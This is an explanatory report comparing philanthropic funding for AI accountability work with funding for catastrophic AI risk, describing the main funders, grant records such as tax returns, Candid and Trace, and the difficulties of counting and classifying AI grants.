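# Philanthropic funding for AI accountability and for catastrophic AI risk: how much each receives, and how it is measured

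## The two groups of funders and what is being compared

Two groups of philanthropic funders pay for work on the harms of artificial intelligence (AI). Mainstream foundations, such as the Ford and MacArthur foundations in the United States, have broad social aims and started funding AI work late. They are the main source of AI accountability philanthropy, which funds work on AI's effects on rights, fairness, labour, democracy and corporate power, and on the rules that govern AI. Catastrophic-risk philanthropy aims to prevent very large-scale harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control and human extinction. Its largest source is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. No published data series covers both kinds of giving using a single definition.

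### How grantmaking works

A foundation is a nonprofit that gives money away, usually the income from investments that a rich founder left to it. Its staff choose people and organisations to receive grants, which are money for a charitable purpose that the recipient, called the grantee, does not repay. Some grants fund a particular project, while others are general operating support, which the grantee can spend on any of its work. Large grants often run for several years, with the funder approving the full sum at the start and paying it in instalments. "What Ford gave in 2023" can therefore mean either the total it approved that year or the total it paid out, and the two can be quite different.

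Donors who want to act together can set up a pooled fund, which they all pay into and a single staff makes grants from. Humanity AI, a coalition of ten US foundations that started in October 2025, uses one for part of its work. According to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, each member makes grants from its own budget in line with the shared aims, and the charity Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages the pooled fund.

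A donor adviser need not have any money of its own. It studies causes and tells wealthy people where theirs would do the most good. Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, introduces donors to experts, briefs them on risks and shows them grants it recommends, with the reasoning. (A donor-advised fund is something else, despite the name. It is a charitable investment account with a sponsor, such as the charitable arm of Fidelity. As Stanford's *Donor Advised Funds (DAFs)* explains, the donor gets a tax deduction for paying in, and can then only recommend grants, which the sponsor approves.)

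Many organisations do several of these jobs. Coefficient Giving advises donors, runs pooled funds and chooses grants that another foundation, Good Ventures, pays for. The same grant can therefore be listed under both the donor's name and the adviser's, and a careless count will include it twice.

### The mainstream foundations

The mainstream foundations mostly came to AI through earlier work on the internet and civil rights. According to Open Society Foundations, five of them formed the NetGain Partnership in February 2015: Ford, MacArthur, Knight (best known for supporting journalism), George Soros's Open Society Foundations, and Mozilla (which owns the maker of the Firefox browser). The partnership says each founder wanted to understand how digital technologies, including algorithms, would help or hurt the causes it already worked on. The five committed a combined $18 million to "public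 interest technology". The MacArthur Foundation lists fellowships for technologists in journalism, science and public policy, and a programme on how technology affects civil liberties, civil rights and consumer protection.

Research on bias gave them a more definite target. The computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found racial and gender bias in facial-recognition tools. Their work persuaded Amazon, IBM and other companies to pull back on the technology in 2020, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023). Both women run organisations that are good examples of accountability grantees, each with fairly modest funding from five funders. Gebru launched the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in 2021 to study harms to marginalised groups independently of the big technology companies, with $3.7 million from MacArthur,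 Ford, Open Society, the Kapor Center and the Rockefeller Foundation. Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, which combines research with advocacy, had received at least $1.9 million from Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller, Mozilla and the Sloan Foundation by the time of the article.

Universities received larger sums. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, run by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab, received $26 million between 2017 and 2022. Its four donors were Knight, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and Luminate, which is part of the philanthropic group of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Omidyar Network, a separate organisation in that group, has been harder to classify. The Chronicle of Philanthropy found that it supported both nonprofits that use AI for scientific innovation and nonprofits that defend data privacy and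 push for regulation.

Humanity AI is the closest these funders have to a common statement of purpose. Its stated aim is to give people a stake in the future of AI, rather than leave decisions to a handful of companies, and its five areas are democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Omidyar Network and MacArthur chair it jointly. Ford, Mozilla and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation are also founding members, but Knight, Hewlett and Open Society are not, so the coalition's figures don't cover everything mainstream foundations spend. It also includes newcomers to the subject, such as the Mellon and Doris Duke foundations, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* describes as supporters of the humanities.

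The grants vary in purpose. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* includes $2 million for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, to expand its work on national security, and $1 million for the Pulitzer Center's network of journalists who report on AI's effects. Another $500,000 goes to the Human Rights Data Analysis Group to build AI infrastructure for civil society, which is closer to using AI than to scrutinising it. In September 2026 Humanity AI (2026) opened a $10 million call for community-led projects that explicitly invited applicants who had never seen themselves as having a role in shaping AI.

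### The catastrophic-risk funders

Catastrophic-risk philanthropy has narrower origins, which Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace to a few research institutes and the online communities around them. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. In 2005 the institute began working on the dangers instead, after its staff realised that such AI could do enormous harm and even cause human extinction. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford brought the same concern into academia. MIRI's circle grew into the "rationalist" community, which gathered on the blog LessWrong. From the early 2010s, that community increasingly overlapped with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to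 work out where giving does the most good.

Early funding for work on catastrophic AI risk came from a few private donors. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the newly founded Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy became the field's main grantmaker soon afterwards.

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that for most of the organisation's history its people had been "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures, and that many outsiders treated the two as the same. By 2025 work with other donors had become a core activity,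 so the organisation also turned its internal programmes into funds that other donors can join and, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported, offered free advice to anyone planning to give significant amounts. Grants made under the old and new names should be counted as a single series.

AI is only one of Coefficient Giving's causes, alongside global health, farm animal welfare and others. Its purpose within AI is fairly clear from *Request for Proposals*, a notice of its AI governance funding with a January 2026 deadline, which sought projects that help mitigate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. A typical grantee is MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, when the programme was a side project of some students at Stanford. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent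 full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each of around 100 scholars, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This kind of spending, called field-building, enlarges a field rather than answering one of its questions, and it makes up a good part of what these funders do.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped to create Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains that, for every application, each of twelve evaluators entered a function giving the value of an additional dollar at each level of funding. They revised these functions as they argued with one another. Tallinn entered functions for how far to defer to each evaluator. Software used these inputs to simulate many ways of delegating the budget, and Tallinn could then adjust the amounts.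 The results included about $2 million for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, and $1.6 million for MIRI, most of it as a promise to match other people's donations.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) stated mission is the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, which covers much more than AI. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025) found that the vast majority of that year's money went to AI, and the rest went to biosecurity, fertility, longevity and other causes. SFF also has a "Fairness Track", which it describes as a search for ways to use AI to empower the disempowered. In 2025 its evaluators recommended $170,000 for a responsible-AI laboratory at Cornell University, the kind of grant Ford might also make.

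Longview Philanthropy has grant programmes on AI and nuclear weapons, but concentrates on large donors. It offers AI safety advice to people who want to give more than $100,000 a year, and runs a private pooled fund. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* describes this fund as supporting research, advocacy and field-building to shape how companies develop frontier AI and how governments regulate it. Longview's fund for the general public drew more than 2,000 donors and granted over $3.5 million from August 2022. Longview decided in 2026 to close the public fund because, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, Longview's comparative advantage lay in advising major donors.

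Macroscopic Ventures is the least familiar of the four, partly because it has had three names. It started in Switzerland in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to *Polaris Ventures*, an entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. It aims to reduce existential risks from conflict and from the misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and to improve the welfare of AI systems themselves. Its best-known grantee is the Cooperative AI Foundation, to which it committed $15 million for research on the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI. Macroscopic also makes investments, and the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists two early funding rounds of the AI company Anthropic among its past ones. Investments can return a profit, so they do not belong in a total of grants.

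### Why people compare the totals

Donors use funding totals to judge which work is neglected. Coefficient Giving (2025) picks causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness, meaning how little philanthropic money a cause already attracts. Other things being equal, an additional dollar does more good where there is less funding. Coefficient estimated that only $10–15 million a year of philanthropy went to reducing lead exposure, under 1% of the funding for tuberculosis or malaria. That low figure was part of the case for a new fund, to which twelve partners committed more than $125 million. Longview Philanthropy makes a similar argument for AI safety, telling donors that gaps left by the largest funders can make an additional donation several times more valuable. A total that is wrong by a factor of two or three could therefore lead donors to give to the wrong cause. Even a correct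 total measures only what others spend, and a cause may have little funding because nobody has found much worth funding in it.

Critics use the same totals to judge whose view of AI is being funded. Campos and Schiff write that people on the AI ethics side call fears of catastrophe overblown, even pseudoscientific, and a distraction from bias and privacy, while some on the safety side answer that a catastrophe would be far worse than those harms. They say competition for attention and funding has turned this disagreement into resentment. Open Philanthropy's role as a funder helps explain why. Its grants trained young researchers, paid for conferences and kept whole institutes going, and Campos and Schiff think this let it express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels. But money is only a rough guide to influence, some of which would be hard to see from a list of grants.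 In the same chapter, they credit the AI ethics movement with unusual success in getting its concerns into government policy documents.

### What the comparison includes

Two earlier ways of classifying donors help define the boundary between the two groups. In 2023 the Chronicle of Philanthropy, which discloses that it receives financial support from Ford, MacArthur, Open Society and Hewlett, divided AI donors into enthusiasts and sceptics. It suggested that donors with technology fortunes tended to be enthusiasts, which is doubtful, since the money behind Hewlett, Packard, Omidyar Network and Mozilla all came from technology. The division itself is more useful, because it puts Musk and Open Philanthropy among the sceptics with Ford and MacArthur. Campos and Schiff separate AI as a tool for charitable work from AI as a subject of concern, then divide the latter into AI ethics and extreme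 risk.

Following Campos and Schiff, this report compares funding for AI accountability with funding for catastrophic AI risk and leaves out AI-for-good grants, which pay for AI as a tool in fields such as health or farming. It compares how many US dollars each group of funders granted per year, from 2018 to 2026, for its own kind of work on AI. Both groups were already making such grants by 2018.

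The comparison excludes company research budgets and government money, although both strongly affect what work gets done. Anamitra Deb of Omidyar Network told the Chronicle that philanthropy was "just a drop in the bucket" beside the technology companies and the regulators, so the ratio between the two groups does not show how either compares with the industry it hopes to influence. Some philanthropic money is also hard to assign to either group. Packard and Tallinn both contributed to the AI Safety Fund, along with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The OpenAI Foundation, whose programmes run from curing diseases to "AI resilience", fits neither group.

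## Where grant records come from and what they miss

Any estimate of what the two groups spend must start from lists of individual grants. A US grant usually appears first on the funder's website, if the funder lists grants there, and a year or more later on its tax return. The nonprofit Candid collects both kinds of record in one database, and some smaller projects track grants in a particular field. Some records are missing at every stage, and the gaps affect the two groups differently.

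### Funders' own lists

A funder's staff write the grant entries on its website, so these appear quickly and are fairly detailed. Hewlett Foundation's *Omidyar Network*, the public record of a $290,200 grant, gives the award date (1 June 2023), the length (13 months), the type of support and a short account of the purpose. Packard Foundation's *Candid* lists four grants to the data provider, one from 2026, and gives the year, length, amount, funding area and purpose of each. The purpose can be as brief as "for general operating support".

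Funders publish these lists voluntarily and decide what to include. Luminate launched a database of its current grants and investments in June 2019, according to Simply Secure's *On Trust and Transparency*. Such a list is little help with earlier years unless the funder keeps finished grants on it. Many foundations have no list. In Aspen Institute's *Comments on U.S. Tax-Exempt Income Tax Return, Form 990 Series* (2025), a group of nonprofits and scholars told the US tax agency that most US foundations do not have a website.

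Two records from one organisation can also disagree. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders from a platform that raises money for AI safety projects, reports that the Long-Term Future Fund's public grants database showed $0.69 million in grants for 2026, while the fund's own payout chart showed $1.52 million. The database figure had more than doubled in two weeks because staff had added seven back-dated grants.

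### Tax returns

A private foundation in the United States must report its grants on Form 990-PF, its annual return to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF* (2026), line 3a of Part XIV lists every grant the foundation paid during the year, and line 3b lists every grant it approved that year but has not yet paid. Each entry includes the recipient's name, address and legal status, as well as the grant's amount and purpose. The purpose must be more specific than "grant" or "contribution". A grant on line 3b moves to line 3a when the foundation pays it, so adding up both lines over several years would count some money twice.

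Foundations must let the public see these returns. The basic fine for refusing is capped at $13,000 per return, which is trivial for a foundation the size of Ford, but wilfully filing a fraudulent return is a crime.

The returns are slow to appear. If a foundation whose accounts follow the calendar year pays a grant in January 2024, its return for that year is due on 15 May 2025, and the IRS's *Annual exempt organization return* allows an automatic six-month extension, to November. The IRS then has to publish the return. Candid's *Grants data fact sheet* puts the time from filing to arrival at Candid at six months to two years. The grant could reach Candid in November 2025 if the foundation filed on the due date and the return arrived six months later, or as late as November 2027 if the foundation used the full extension and the return took two years.

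Candid's rule of thumb is that US data for a given year are complete about two years after that year ends. By that rule, the 2024 data are complete only at the end of 2026, and 2025 and 2026 are still well short. Uchida (2026), in *Who funds your nonprofit?*, reports that Candid had received just under 100,000 filings of all types for 2025 by January 2026, compared with nearly 700,000 for a normal year. (Most organisations' returns for 2025 were not yet due.)

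The earliest years have gaps for other reasons. Most filers did not have to file electronically until tax years starting after 1 July 2019, according to funder-graph's *Methodology*, which documents a dataset of grants taken from IRS files. The files for earlier years are therefore incomplete. The Aspen Institute group complained that the IRS had also not published its yearly data extracts for the 990-PF returns it processed in 2017, 2018 and 2019. For almost three years between 2020 and 2023, the IRS posted returns months or years late, which left Candid with gaps in its data for 2019 and 2020.

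Among funders that reported giving at least $500,000 in a year, Candid found over 2,000 cases between fiscal years 2019 and 2024 where the IRS's machine-readable file of the return had no grant list or only part of one. Some had a single entry, to a recipient called "See attachment". In many cases the PDF copy had no list either. The Aspen Institute letter puts the missing grants at billions of dollars. Reading the files that do contain grants seems much less of a problem, since funder-graph reports that its totals are within 1% of the filer's own total for more than 99.9% of the 990-PF returns that state one.

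Form 990-PF also does not ask for the recipient's tax number. Public charities that make grants file the ordinary Form 990, which requires the number. For a private foundation's grants, researchers must match recipients by name and address, which is error-prone when organisations have similar names or change their names.

These problems probably cause a larger undercount of accountability funding than of catastrophic-risk funding. The accountability total depends on many US foundations, each with AI grants scattered among grants for other causes. Much of the catastrophic-risk money comes from a few funders, and the largest of them publishes its own list of grants.

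### How a donor's legal form affects the record

The Ford Foundation files Form 990-PF because it is a private foundation. It also sends its grants data directly to Candid (Clerkin, 2023, *Five myths and misconceptions about Candid's grant data*), so a Ford grant that is missing from the IRS files can still be in Candid's database.

Good Ventures is also a private foundation, so the grants it pays for on Coefficient Giving's advice should appear both on its tax return and on Coefficient's own list. The return can therefore be used to check the list, since a grant that Coefficient leaves off should eventually appear on the return if Good Ventures Foundation paid for it.

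Tax years can also differ from calendar years. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for tax year 2022 covers July 2022 to June 2023, so half of it falls in calendar year 2023. The foundation's total spending also doesn't indicate how much it spends on AI. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* shows expenses of $377 million for 2024, and the OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles* report $203.4 million of giving that year for international development alone.

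Omidyar Network combines a private foundation with a limited liability company (LLC), an ordinary business form that some wealthy donors use for their giving. It makes grants through the foundation, which publishes its 990-PFs and audited accounts, and for-profit investments through the LLC. The investments account for over $739 million of the $1.94 billion or more it has committed since it began. The audited accounts come out much sooner than the IRS's files. For example, auditors signed off the foundation's 2025 accounts on 11 June 2026 (Omidyar Network, 2026).

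The LLC can also fund nonprofits that are not charities. Omidyar Network's *Our Approach* gives the example of 501(c)(4) social welfare organisations, which US law allows to lobby far more freely than charities. Only tax-exempt organisations have to file a Form 990, according to Instrumentl, a company that sells grant-search software, so an LLC does not have to publish its grants this way. If Omidyar Network paid for a campaign on AI legislation through its LLC, the money might never appear in a public grants database. Accountability funding would then look smaller than it is, though nobody outside can tell by how much. Donors worried about catastrophic risk can use an LLC too.

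Grants from donor-advised funds are recorded without the donor's name. The fund's sponsor is usually a public charity, so it lists its grants on Form 990 with each recipient's tax number. The grant then appears to come from the sponsor, such as Fidelity's charitable arm, and a search for the donor doesn't find it. Some of Longview Philanthropy's clients may well give this way. Counting grants by recipient would include that money, but counting them funder by funder would miss it.

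Jaan Tallinn's giving is even harder to trace through official records, because he is an individual based in Estonia and gifts from his own money do not have to appear on any public US return. Outsiders know about it mostly through voluntary disclosure, especially by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). In its main 2026 round, SFF attributed $34.10 million of its recommendations to Tallinn and $29.03 million to Dustin Moskovitz, who joined as a second funder that year.

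These are recommendations, and they can change. SFF announced $64.58 million on 30 September, and by 15 October Manifund found that the total had fallen to $63.13 million. In between, SFF had withdrawn one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements. Moskovitz's share could appear on a foundation's tax return or on no public return at all, depending on whether he, Good Ventures or another vehicle pays it.

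Tallinn also gives outside SFF. In July 2026, the organisers of Lightcone Commons, a new joint grant round, listed a tentative $10 million from him in their announcement, on condition that other funders matched it. By November, the website no longer gave his amount, though it still named him as a funder.

Other catastrophic-risk funders are also based abroad. Macroscopic Ventures is Swiss, and the Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety work in Europe and Asia, has entities in Britain and Sweden. Astralis publishes no totals on its website. The figure of more than $60 million "mobilized" in 2026 comes from a job advertisement that Manifund found on another site. Candid relies mainly on self-reporting for grants outside the United States and describes its coverage there as an unknown share of the total. Anyone using Candid alone would therefore undercount catastrophic-risk funding.

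### Candid

Candid is the usual starting point for counting grants by mainstream foundations. It processes about three million grants a year, worth more than $180 billion. Most of its records come from tax filings, including those of about 80,000 US foundations. Clerkin found that IRS forms supplied around 90% of the records for 2018 to 2021, funders 8–9%, and websites, press releases and news reports the remaining 1–2%.

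A grant record includes at least the funder, recipient, location, fiscal year and amount. Funders that report directly can add a title, a description and the people or places the grant is meant to benefit. Tax returns usually contain much less text, which makes it harder to tell whether a grant was about AI.

When the same grant appears in more than one source, Candid follows a fixed order of preference: a complete list from the funder, then the tax return, then news reports gathered by its staff. Staff also correct addresses, merge duplicate organisations and revise subject codes. The database changes every day, so the same search in March and October can give different totals for the same past year.

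This makes trends hard to read. A funder may seem to double its giving because Candid obtained its full grant list in one year but not the year before. To address this, Candid sells a cleaner dataset, the Foundation 1000, which covers grants of at least $10,000 from the 1,000 largest US funders in each year. It works well for tracking Ford or MacArthur, but would leave out small foundations and any large donor that does not give through a US institution.

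Data drawn from news reports has a different bias, because donors who publicise their gifts are more likely to appear in it. The National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, a watchdog group, once criticised an article based on Candid's early data for this reason, and Candid accepted the point. The same bias applies to AI funding, where a coalition that launches with $500 million is much easier to find than a donor who gives quietly.

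Candid's method for avoiding double counting can remove too much. When Candid calculates an overall total, it leaves out grants to any organisation that also appears in the data as a grantmaker, because the money may be passed on. It does this even if the grant was for the organisation's own work. For instance, the rule could exclude Hewlett's $290,200 grant to Omidyar Network, which was for a programme on racial equity and inclusion. Many AI safety organisations both run programmes and make grants. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work in the field, received a three-year general support grant of $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025 and had made $9.15 million in grants by November 2026. If BlueDot appeared as a grantmaker, the rule would exclude the whole $25.6 million.

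Checking a figure from Candid can be expensive. Candid's *Pricing* lists a free plan that allows one full profile a month and a Premium plan, with full grant histories and downloads, that starts at $3,499 a year. A plan for funders starts at $4,999. Nonprofits with under $1 million in revenue or operating expenses can get Premium access by earning Candid's Gold Seal of Transparency, but independent researchers cannot earn the seal. *Nonprofit Explorer* (2013), by Suozzo, Glassford and colleagues at the newsroom ProPublica, is one free source of the underlying tax forms, with filings going back to 2001. Researchers who use it have to find the AI grants and clean the data themselves.

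Candid itself is short of money. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *As AI Advances, Candid Cuts Staff, Bets Its Future on Data* (February 2026) reported projected revenue of $38.5 million for 2025, the lowest since 2018 and down from a high of $55 million five years earlier. Candid had also laid off 42 people, about a fifth of its staff.

Candid's chief executive, Ann Mei Chang, blamed a drop in users and foundations' falling interest in paying for shared "infrastructure". The Packard Foundation's grants to Candid fit the second explanation, falling from $230,000 in both 2023 and 2024 to $180,000 in 2025 and $100,000 in 2026. Nathan Dietz, who studies nonprofits at the University of Maryland, gave another reason, which was that other projects could offer free searches of the same returns once electronic filing became compulsory.

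Chang plans to rely less on the IRS and collect more data directly from foundations and from the web. In December 2025 Candid also agreed to supply data to Anthropic's Claude assistant, though the deal did not guarantee Candid any income. If the plan works, figures for recent years should improve, probably first for large mainstream foundations that already share their data. But the layoffs came before any improvement, and Candid's staff still review about 25,000 large grants a year by hand.

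### Trace and the lack of an accountability equivalent

Manifund's *Trace* is a free database dedicated to catastrophic-risk funding. In August 2026, it covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003, in over 4,500 grants from more than 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients. It combines grant lists from Coefficient, SFF and other funders with tax filings, disclosures by recipients and a separate source for Tallinn's donations. Anyone can download the data and inspect the code. Most of its sources were last updated in late August 2026, so it can include grants long before the IRS publishes a return.

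The $2.8 billion includes estimates as well as documented grants. Where funders publish little, Manifund adds its own "best guesses" and marks them as estimates. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is an extreme case. Trace lists $47 million for the fund since it began, but Manifund says that individual grants account for only 9%. The other 91%, about $43 million, is mostly lump-sum estimates. These estimates are better than entering zero for a funder that clearly spends money, but they make the total less certain and could be too high or too low.

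The total also includes funding that should not count as catastrophic-risk philanthropy. Trace's sources include the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and the OpenAI Foundation, which belongs to neither group. AI software assigns most of the cause labels, and Manifund warns that they may be inaccurate.

Accountability grants do not appear to have an equally detailed public tracker. Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network are not among Trace's named sources, although Trace could include some of their grants through tax filings. NSF's *A Longitudinal Foundation Grants Database* describes an open-data project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst that uses language models to classify foundation grants from tax filings. The project has just under $300,000 in US government funding, covers five metropolitan areas from 2020 to 2023, and is not specific to AI.

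For catastrophic-risk funding, somebody has already searched for small grants, followed up with recipients and estimated what secretive funders gave. For accountability funding, a researcher has to pay for Candid or check foundations' websites one by one, and will almost certainly miss some grants. Comparing Trace's total with a hand-built accountability total would therefore make accountability funding look smaller than it is.

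### A test of Coefficient Giving's list

Even Coefficient Giving, the largest catastrophic-risk funder, has big gaps in its public grants database. Its September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, as Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever. The post also reports that staff had recommended more than $70 million over two years for the lab Redwood Research, and that Coefficient had approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. Manifund found none of the three in the database.

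The three grants total at least $240 million. At the time, the two relevant funds, Navigating Transformative AI and Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities, listed grants worth $240.6 million and $46.3 million for 2026, or $286.9 million in all. Adding the three grants would bring the total to about $527 million, so the list was missing at least 45% of that total. The shortfall may well be larger, since Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in August alone, more than the two funds had listed for the whole year.

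Some of these grants may not have been entered yet, and Coefficient may be slow to list a recommendation it has not finalised. The Redwood money also covers two years, so not all of it would belong in a total of 2026 payments. But anyone who relied on the list in November 2026 would have badly underestimated the year's commitments.

The gap for 2025 was smaller. Coefficient reported committing $351 million that year to the same three kinds of work, while the Navigating Transformative AI fund listed $324.3 million, about 8% less. The categories do not match exactly, so the 8% is only a rough measure of what was missing.

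The 2025 entries also kept changing after the year ended. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the listed 2025 total for the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million. That $12 million revision is larger than MacArthur's $10 million package of AI grants. Manifund infers that Coefficient's staff changed the dates or categories of some grants. If the grants only moved to another year, the annual figures change but the total over several years does not.

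The missing grants to Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman's institute make catastrophic-risk funding look smaller, but only in 2026. For that year, a researcher has to add announced grants by hand, record the date they copied the list, and check later that the same grants have not been listed under a different year.

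## Deciding which grants count

*As the World Races to Accelerate AI* lists the 2025 grants of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a Boston funder of AI and data projects. Amnesty International received $750,000 for its Automated State programme and a new strategy for campaigning on AI. HURIDOCS, another human rights organisation, received $600,000 to build an AI-enabled repository of human rights case law. Both grants involve human rights and AI, but HURIDOCS is using AI to make legal research easier, so only Amnesty's grant pays for accountability work.

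Researchers call this kind of sorting grant coding. They can search for keywords, use an existing list of subjects, sort by recipient or by the funder's programme, or have a language model read each description. Every method wrongly counts some grants (false positives) and misses others (false negatives). These errors can be larger than those caused by gaps in the records. On a strict reading, McGovern's 2025 list contains about $6.5 million of accountability grants, while counting the whole list gives nearly ten times as much.

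### Keyword searches

The easiest method is to search grant descriptions for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". Most of its errors are grants for projects that use AI for some other purpose. For example, any keyword search would include McGovern's $122,500 grant to a project that uses AI and satellite data to look for bark beetle attacks on giant sequoias. The same search would miss the foundation's $200,000 grant for a Latin American coalition on "digital welfare governance", because AI does not appear in the description. It would also miss every grant that the funder describes only as "general support".

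Herzog, Naik and Khan (2021) made an early attempt to total AI philanthropy in *AIMS Philanthropy Project*. They looked for AI, machine learning and data science in five sources: the grant databases of Open Philanthropy and the Rockefeller Foundation, articles in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the nonprofit directory GuideStar, and the 20 winners of a Google competition. For most sources they searched for pairs of words, requiring either both words or just one, and then picked out the relevant results. In GuideStar, 9,094 organisations matched both "machine" and "learning", while 272,385 matched at least one. They kept 188 organisations from all their GuideStar searches.

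Their total was $2.58 billion, across 325 organisations. About $2.22 billion came from the Chronicle's articles, $167 million from Open Philanthropy, $121 million from GuideStar, $56 million from Rockefeller and $25 million from Google. The Chronicle figure includes $300 million from the Knight Foundation for local journalism, which is about 12% of the total and has no obvious connection to AI. The GuideStar figure is what the organisations spend in a year, so adding it to gifts can count the same money twice, once when a donor gives it and again when the recipient spends it. The Rockefeller figures are inconsistent. Herzog and colleagues put the AI-related grants outside the foundation's data and technology programme at $36.5 million, but list $69 million for food alone. The breakdown may show the size of whole programmes.

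Herzog and colleagues set out to measure giving for AI, whether or not the money went to work on its harms, so even a corrected total would not help much here. The most relevant part is the $128 million they found in Open Philanthropy's focus area for risks from advanced AI. They found another $39 million in the funder's other focus areas by searching names and descriptions, with some manual checking. Some of that $39 million was probably catastrophic-risk funding that a search by focus area would have missed, but it also included AI-related grants in land-use reform and farm animal welfare.

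### Candid's subject codes

A taxonomy gives everyone the same categories, so researchers don't each have to invent their own search terms. Candid uses the Philanthropy Classification System, which one of its predecessors developed in 2015. The US tax agency already had a taxonomy, which sorts nonprofits by their missions and activities (Urban Institute, *National Taxonomy of Exempt Entities (NTEE) Codes*). *Open for comment* (Griñó, 2023) reports that Candid's predecessor found this taxonomy didn't capture the sector's work well enough. The newer system covers grants as well as organisations, with separate codes for subject, population served, support strategy (such as general support), transaction type and organisation type.

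The subject codes form a tree. Health, for example, contains public health, which contains communicable disease control. Candid's *Taxonomy example searches* shows 18 top-level subjects, including one for unclassified work, and none is AI or technology governance. AI has had its own code, lower down the tree, only since November 2024. Griñó (2024) explains in *Candid updates its taxonomy with community input* that the system would previously have recorded such work only as "Computer science". Her announcement mentions no separate code for AI governance. When Candid asked for suggestions in early 2022, one of its tests for a new term was whether it would apply to enough grants, and AI governance might well have failed that test at the time.

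The "Public affairs" category doesn't solve the problem, because its definition places policy research about a particular field under that field where possible. A study of AI regulation could therefore get the same AI code as a chatbot for farmers. A researcher can search for grants with both an AI code and a human rights code, but the results might well include HURIDOCS's case-law repository.

Funders can supply codes for their own grants. Otherwise, Candid starts with software that searches the grant's description for phrases matching a code exactly or very closely. A machine-learning classifier then reads the description and, if the funder has provided them, the title and programme area. Staff review grants of at least $250,000 from 1,000 of the largest US funders, and the software cannot override their decisions. Staff may assign a code only if the text contains evidence for it.

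If the description is too vague to code, the grant gets the recipient's codes. General support for an AI policy institute would therefore probably count as AI funding, but general support for a civil rights group with a large AI team would count as civil rights funding. Grants of the second kind are probably the most important false negatives for mainstream foundations, whose grantees often work on many issues.

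Grants from before 2024 can have the AI code because Candid recoded its existing data, about 30 million transactions, when it changed the taxonomy. For each new term, staff wrote a search strategy to find older grants that should have it. The results depend on the wording used at the time, so a 2018 grant for work on "algorithmic decision-making" could lack the AI code if neither the search nor the classifier linked that phrase to AI. Two older Candid products, GuideStar and Foundation Directory, kept the previous taxonomy when the new one came out, so anyone searching there would not have found the AI code.

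Candid's codes also don't show how a grant's money was split among subjects. If a $1 million grant is coded for AI, journalism and human rights, adding up the totals for all three subjects would count it as $3 million.

### Going by the recipient or the funder's programme

Another approach is to list the organisations that work on AI harms and count everything they receive. This works well for specialists such as the AI Now Institute, even when the funder doesn't state a grant's purpose, but badly for large organisations. The Packard Foundation's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* lists three grants to that think tank, totalling $1,525,000. Only one, for $200,000, is for research on AI's benefits and risks for democracy. Counting by recipient would include either all the money or none.

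A specialist organization can also receive a grant for other work. Gates Foundation's *Partnership on AI* (2026) records a $114,000 grant to a nonprofit that works on responsible AI, for consultation on a global index of generative AI adoption and use. Gates filed the grant under "Data Infrastructure", which seems a fair description, but a count by recipient would include it as accountability funding.

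Counting grants by the funder's programme is quick and uses what the funder's staff know about them. But funders don't design their programmes for outside researchers. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants for the same project, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Packard filed the 2025 grant under "Special Initiatives" and the 2026 grant under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance", neither of which mentions AI.

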